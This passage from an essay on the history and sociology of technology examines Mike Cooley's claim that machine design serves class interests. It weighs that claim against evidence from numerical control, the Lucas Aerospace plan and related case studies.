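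Cooley's argument about machines therefore holds even if the claim about the content of science is false. It even requires some knowledge that does not depend on class. Anyone who says engineers could have built a different machine relies on mechanics to show it would have worked. If interests decided which statements are true, Cooley's colleagues at Lucas could not have trusted their own training when they proposed other products.

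Cooley criticised scientific knowledge mainly as incomplete. In later writing he named predictability, repeatability and mathematical quantifiability as the usual tests of what is scientific, and complained that they exclude intuition, subjective judgement and tacit knowledge, the skill that people have but cannot fully put into words. Equations can be correct and still omit something a fitter knows. If engineers build only the equations into a machine, its operators lose the chance to use what the equations omit. The harm then comes from what the engineers left out, so the equations themselves can still be neutral.

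Practical knowledge also has limits. Asbestos workers knew their materials and machines, but this knowledge could not reveal a disease that takes many years to appear. Pathologists and statisticians had to establish that asbestos caused it. Cooley's case is strongest where workers soon see the results of their judgements, as a machinist does when cutting metal.

Young credited Cooley with more than Cooley had attempted. In *Science Is Social Relations*, he listed Cooley's 1975 talk on trade union struggle among the contributions that "begin to answer" Sedgwick. But Sedgwick had asked for examples from sciences such as physics and biology, and a talk about trade unions could hardly supply them. Young also told the 1979 conference that he doubted scientists were becoming proletarian fast enough to merge their politics with those of industrial workers.

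Both sides admired the Lucas workers. Rose and Rose praised their plan for showing that the plants' existing skills and fixed capital could serve useful purposes, and credited TASS draughtsmen with part of its strength. They warned that new defence orders might weaken the demand for other work, and that universities and polytechnics were too eager to take the campaign out of the factories. The Radical Science Journal Collective counted the research centre at North East London Polytechnic among the campaign's achievements. It valued the plan mainly as a challenge to management's control over what engineers design. It denied that workers could simply put existing machinery to new uses, because in general "a new use implies a new practice".

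## Whether machines could have been designed otherwise

The sociologist MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, recommended testing whether interests shape the design of machines by finding cases in which engineers had a real choice and asking why people chose as they did. Such cases are hard to find because defenders of a design have a reason to call it technically necessary, and engineers can get so used to one method that they stop noticing others.

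### Two ways to automate a machine tool

The American historian David Noble, who wrote the introduction to the American edition of *Architect or Bee?*, studied the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts to shape. Noble (1979) explained in *Social Choice in Machine Design* that wartime work on gunfire control had taught engineers how to make a machine follow electrical signals. The harder problem was getting a machinist's knowledge onto a tape.

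In 1946 and 1947, General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed record-playback, a way to automate machine tools. A machinist made one part by hand while the machine recorded its movements on magnetic tape, so the knowledge on the tape was still the machinist's. Playing back the tape produced identical parts. Like numerical control, the method was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, but it needed no programmers or computers.

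Numerical control started from the drawing instead. A programmer described the part mathematically, worked out the path of the cutting tool along as many as five axes, and broke that path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated the first such machine three years later.

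Numerical control won, and record-playback hardly reached the market. Noble gave several ordinary reasons. The Air Force wanted complex parts in difficult materials that neither record-playback nor hand methods could produce. Numerical control also promised larger savings on the templates and fixtures that guide a tool or hold a part in place. Finally, the Air Force paid for its development and adoption, spending at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959. In 1955 it committed to buy more than 100 machines for its contractors' factories, when the only complete one was in the MIT laboratory.

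Noble thought these reasons insufficient, because managers and engineers had also told him they wanted control. One person who saw a demonstration of record-playback had asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". A General Electric engineer who had worked on both systems said that numerical control gave management control of the process, and asked "why shouldn't we have it?" The company had secretly begun its automation project soon after the largest strike in its history, which machinists had led.

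How far this supports Cooley depends on the part being machined. Record-playback was a workable alternative for simpler parts, but not for the most demanding aircraft work, because no machinist could make those shapes for the machine to record. Noble cited a 1968 British study by Erik Christiansen, who found record-playback machines in use in factories, though only six. Machinists kept both their pay scale and control of the whole job only on those machines and on ones that operators set up with a plugboard.

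The Air Force's money also complicates the explanation. It certainly favoured numerical control for reasons other than commercial merit, but the Air Force wanted aircraft, and would have wanted them even if every machinist had been docile. The subsidy explains why numerical control received so much more development. The wish to control labour may explain why firms showed so little interest in the cheaper system for their simpler work, but the evidence for that comes largely from interviews Noble conducted decades later.

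### What the critics said

Noble expanded the study into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984). According to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, most academic reviewers liked it. The historian Merritt Roe Smith praised the research but objected that Noble was careless about chronology and passed over economic explanations in favour of social and political ones. The labour historian David Brody agreed that workers' control mattered, but he found the book dogmatic and pointed out that the military and corporations wanted different things.

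Noble had considered costs but had little data on them. Firms seldom checked whether a new machine had repaid its price, and departments supplied figures that made them look good. He reported that some early buyers went bankrupt after believing the salesmen. Without reliable figures, it is hard to say whether numerical control was the cheaper choice.

B. Kuttner, president of the Michigan firm Computer Tool and Die Systems, raised a more practical objection in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books. Kuttner wrote that small jobbing shops owned about 90 per cent of numerically controlled machines and used them for batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, for which neither hand work nor a specially built machine was economical. In Kuttner's experience, switching to these machines succeeded only under an experienced machinist, who now planned the cutting as well as doing it. Kuttner called this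 "the opposite of deskilling (from bee to architect)".

The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied with figures from a 1983 survey. Plants with more than 100 employees had 60 per cent of all machine tools and 60 per cent of the numerically controlled ones, so Kuttner's 90 per cent was much too high. But the same figures count against Noble's argument that the technology favoured large firms. By 1983 small plants had the same share of numerically controlled tools as of all machine tools, and their share of the numerically controlled ones was growing as prices fell.

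Kuttner made an exception for aerospace, where firms had separated programming from cutting. Cooley's employer, Lucas, was an aerospace firm, so he was generalising from the industry where the separation had gone furthest. An engineer in a ten-person toolmaking shop might have seen something quite different.

### The same machine in Massachusetts and Norway

Noble visited factories and found that numerical control had not done what its buyers hoped. Drills wandered, castings sprang out of shape and programs contained mistakes, so someone who understood metal had to stand by to intervene. Many firms put unskilled operators on the machines, then saw their error and upgraded the job. Operators turned the speed dial down to 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 per cent, and others locked the dials, which stopped operators from making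 the corrections needed to make good parts. Noble concluded that deskilling had, on the whole, "not taken place as expected".

He also compared a General Electric plant at Lynn, Massachusetts, with a state-owned weapons factory at Kongsberg in Norway. The two had similar numbers of employees, made similar products and used the same type of machine, a later version of numerical control with a computer that let people edit programs on the shop floor. At Lynn only supervisors and programmers could edit them, and managers often locked the controls. If a program failed on the night shift, when the programmers were at home, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At Kongsberg, where one programmer told Noble that "the operator knows best", all operators learned programming. They routinely changed the order of operations or rewrote whole programs, and a programmer then approved the corrected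 version.

This comparison is good evidence that numerical control did not force firms to take planning away from machinists. It is weaker evidence that the design was to blame, because two employers used the same kind of machine in different ways, as the use-abuse view would predict. The difference came largely from the Norwegian metalworkers' union, which in 1971 had hired the government's computing centre to study the new systems. But the union also paid attention to design. The Kongsberg workers had a "data shop steward", who examined each proposed system for features that would let managers measure individual performance. Once such a feature is in place, workers depend on the employer's promise not to use it.

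### McCormick's moulding machines

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the American political theorist Winner (1980) described a case in which technical merit clearly did not decide the choice of machinery. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines in the foundry of his Chicago reaper works, at an estimated cost of $500,000. He was fighting the National Union of Iron Molders and wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men". Unskilled workers could run the machines, but the castings were worse and cost more than those the skilled moulders had made. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

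Winner took the story from the historian Robert Ozanne, and it refutes the assumption that employers mechanise only to become more efficient. It shows much less about design, because nothing in Winner's account suggests that the inventors built the machines to break a union. McCormick bought an untested device and used it for that purpose, so a defender of the use-abuse view could accept the whole story.

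Winner then distinguished cases of this kind from technologies he called inherently political. In the flexible cases, people could have built or arranged a similar device with very different political results, and the choice settles a dispute in a particular community. With an inherently political technology, people have no such choice. The atom bomb is his clearest example, since as long as it exists someone must keep it under a rigid chain of command, whatever the form of government. He added that writers often confuse a technology that *requires* a social order with one that is merely *strongly compatible* with it. Advocates of solar power, for instance, said that it suited a decentralised democracy, not that it required one.

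The distinction matters to Cooley because Engels had put factories in the first group. In an 1872 essay, Engels argued that the steam engine fixes the hours and pace of work in a cotton mill, so workers would have to submit to its discipline even if a revolution made them the owners. If that were true of modern machine shops, changing the owner or the design would not help much. The Kongsberg case suggests that numerical control belongs with the merely compatible technologies. Winner left the question open for railways, refineries and other large systems, where the evidence showed that central management worked but did not show that it was the only arrangement that could.

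### The Lucas Plan

Cooley and his colleagues at Lucas Aerospace tried to show that alternative technologies were possible by designing some themselves. About half of the company's output went to defence, and it had cut some 5,000 jobs between 1970 and 1975. Shop stewards from its sites across the country had formed a joint committee, the Combine, which bridged the usual divisions between unions. In November 1974 a delegation met Tony Benn, the industry secretary, and left with the idea that the Combine should write its own corporate plan.

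Smith (2014) recounts in *Socially Useful Production* that the Combine began by writing to 180 experts, universities, unions and other bodies for ideas, and received three replies. It then sent its own members a questionnaire about the skills and equipment at each plant and what they might make with them, which brought a much better response. The resulting plan took a year to write and included more than 150 products, with market analyses, training schemes and a proposal for teams in which designers and shop-floor workers would share their knowledge.

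The Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Steward Committee (1976) called the plan "a contingency strategy as a positive alternative to recession and redundancies". It presented the document in January 1976 at a press conference above a Fleet Street pub. *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (Mc Loughlin, 2017) describes products including the "hobcart", a vehicle for children with spina bifida that already had a prototype, and a heat pump, which warms a building on the same principle as a refrigerator cools food. The plan also included a bus that could run on both roads and railway lines. Richard Fletcher of North East London Polytechnic had suggested the bus in one of the three replies, so the idea did not come from the shop floor.

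Management rejected the plan, saying that defence cuts had hardly affected the company and that civil and military aircraft were already socially useful. It would not negotiate with the Combine and referred the matter to local consultation with the unions. The ministers who succeeded Benn's team took a similar position. Les Huckfield, a junior industry minister, called the plan "a worthwhile initiative" but thought that a large move out of defence would take about five years. He warned that new markets needed heavy investment, and that Lucas workers might take jobs from people who already made such goods. Managers first discussed the plan with the Combine three years later, in a television studio.

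The plan proved that a workforce could produce detailed technical proposals that its managers had not asked for. MacKenzie valued this because it made the existence of a choice "actual rather than merely hypothetical". The plan could not prove that the products would have covered their costs, because Lucas never put them into production. Heat pumps have since become a mass-market product, but Lucas might still have lost money on them in 1976. Nor does the refusal prove a political motive. Managers who cared only about their authority would have turned down even good products, but managers who cared only about profit might also have turned down 150 untried ones.

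But Huckfield's point about markets was weaker than it looks. The government was the main customer for military aircraft, and he argued that exports worth £850 million a year depended on the armed services buying the same equipment. Having created this market, the state could have helped to create another. Whether to do so was a decision about public spending, which is roughly what the Combine had said.

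Most of the plan also concerned what to make, not how to design the machines that make it. The proposal closest to Cooley's argument was for telechiric devices, which Meredith Thring of Queen Mary College had suggested in another of the three replies. These devices reproduce the movements of the operator's hands at a distance, for example somewhere too dangerous to enter. Like record-playback, they extend a skill that the worker keeps.

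### Does competition leave a choice?

A firm in a competitive market may not be free to choose the machine that is better to work with. If a rival's design cuts costs, the firm must copy it or lose its customers, whatever its owner's attitude to workers. Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester shows how strong this pressure can be. The machine cost more than $50,000 and saved Californian growers five to seven dollars a ton. Between the early 1960s and 1973 the number of growers fell from about 4,000 to about 600, and by the late 1970s some 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Two researchers who studied the case found no sign that the inventors had wanted these losses.

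But competition can select only from designs that somebody has developed. Researchers at the University of California had worked on the harvester since the late 1940s and had bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could withstand it. Farmworkers' lawyers sued the university for spending tax money on research that helped a few large growers. In this case, as in the Air Force's support for numerical control, a public body had decided which machine to develop before competition began. Winner noted that this early stage is when there is the most freedom to choose.

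Competing firms also differ in the machines they find profitable. MacKenzie drew on the economic historian William Lazonick, who studied cotton spinning in Lancashire and New England. Lancashire mill owners preferred an older machine, the spinning mule, while New England owners preferred ring spinning. Their choices depended on wages and prices, and also on the relations that had developed between employers and spinners in each place. Lancashire later lost most of its cotton industry to foreign competition, so competition may eventually limit firms' freedom to choose different machines.

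### Braverman and the question of skill

Cooley's warnings about deskilling resemble the argument of Harry Braverman, an American metalworker turned publisher. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Braverman held that managers in modern capitalism systematically separate the planning of work from its execution, and use machinery to do so. The book started a long debate, which MacKenzie summed up by calling deskilling only "a tendency". Employers want profit, and controlling workers is only one way to get it. Supervisors cost money, and some firms do better by giving employees responsibility and winning their loyalty. New technology also creates skilled jobs, such as computer programming.

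These criticisms are right about the general claim, and Noble's visits to factories support them, but they do not answer Cooley's complaint, which concerned particular people. If a factory takes planning away from 50 machinists and hires five programmers, the new jobs are skilled, but most of the machinists will not get them. Most of the programmers at Kongsberg had started as machine operators, so the same technology can help workers advance when the employer trains them for it. Cooley had good evidence that skill moved out of reach of the people who had it, but not that it disappeared from the industry.

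Defending skill can also mean acting against other workers, as it partly did in one of the better examples of workers influencing which design succeeded. MacKenzie described Cynthia Cockburn's research on British typesetting, where employers wanted a machine that would let them replace well-paid compositors. The Linotype, which prevailed, kept the job whole, while its rival, the Hattersley, split it into simpler tasks. The compositors' union welcomed the Linotype because it did not depend on "boy or girl labour", and campaigned to keep women out of the trade.

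### Human-centred systems

Lucas effectively dismissed Cooley in 1981. Cooley won the Right Livelihood Award that year and went on to work for the Greater London Council, whose enterprise board supported workshops where local people could develop products. Smith found that the projects that outlasted the council's abolition were mostly those that could be presented as training or small-business support. He also traced the plan's influence on later methods for involving users and the public in design.

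Cooley called his alternative "human-centred systems", meaning technology that preserves or increases the skill of the people who use it. Manufacturers were slow to adopt the idea. Corbett (1996) surveyed makers of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain, Germany and Japan in *The Development of user-centered advanced manufacturing technology*. The makers served different customers but held similar views of the best design, which put the technology before the user. This could mean that engineers share a prejudice, as Noble thought, or that such machines sell better, but we cannot tell which from a survey of producers' opinions.

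The idea lasted longer in the study of computing. In 1987 Cooley became founding chairman of *AI & Society*, a journal on the social effects of technology that covered artificial intelligence when few workplaces used it. South East Technological University in Waterford, which holds his papers, introduced an award in his name in 2025 and gave it to Michael D. Higgins, the former President of Ireland, the following year for his advocacy of human-centred technology.
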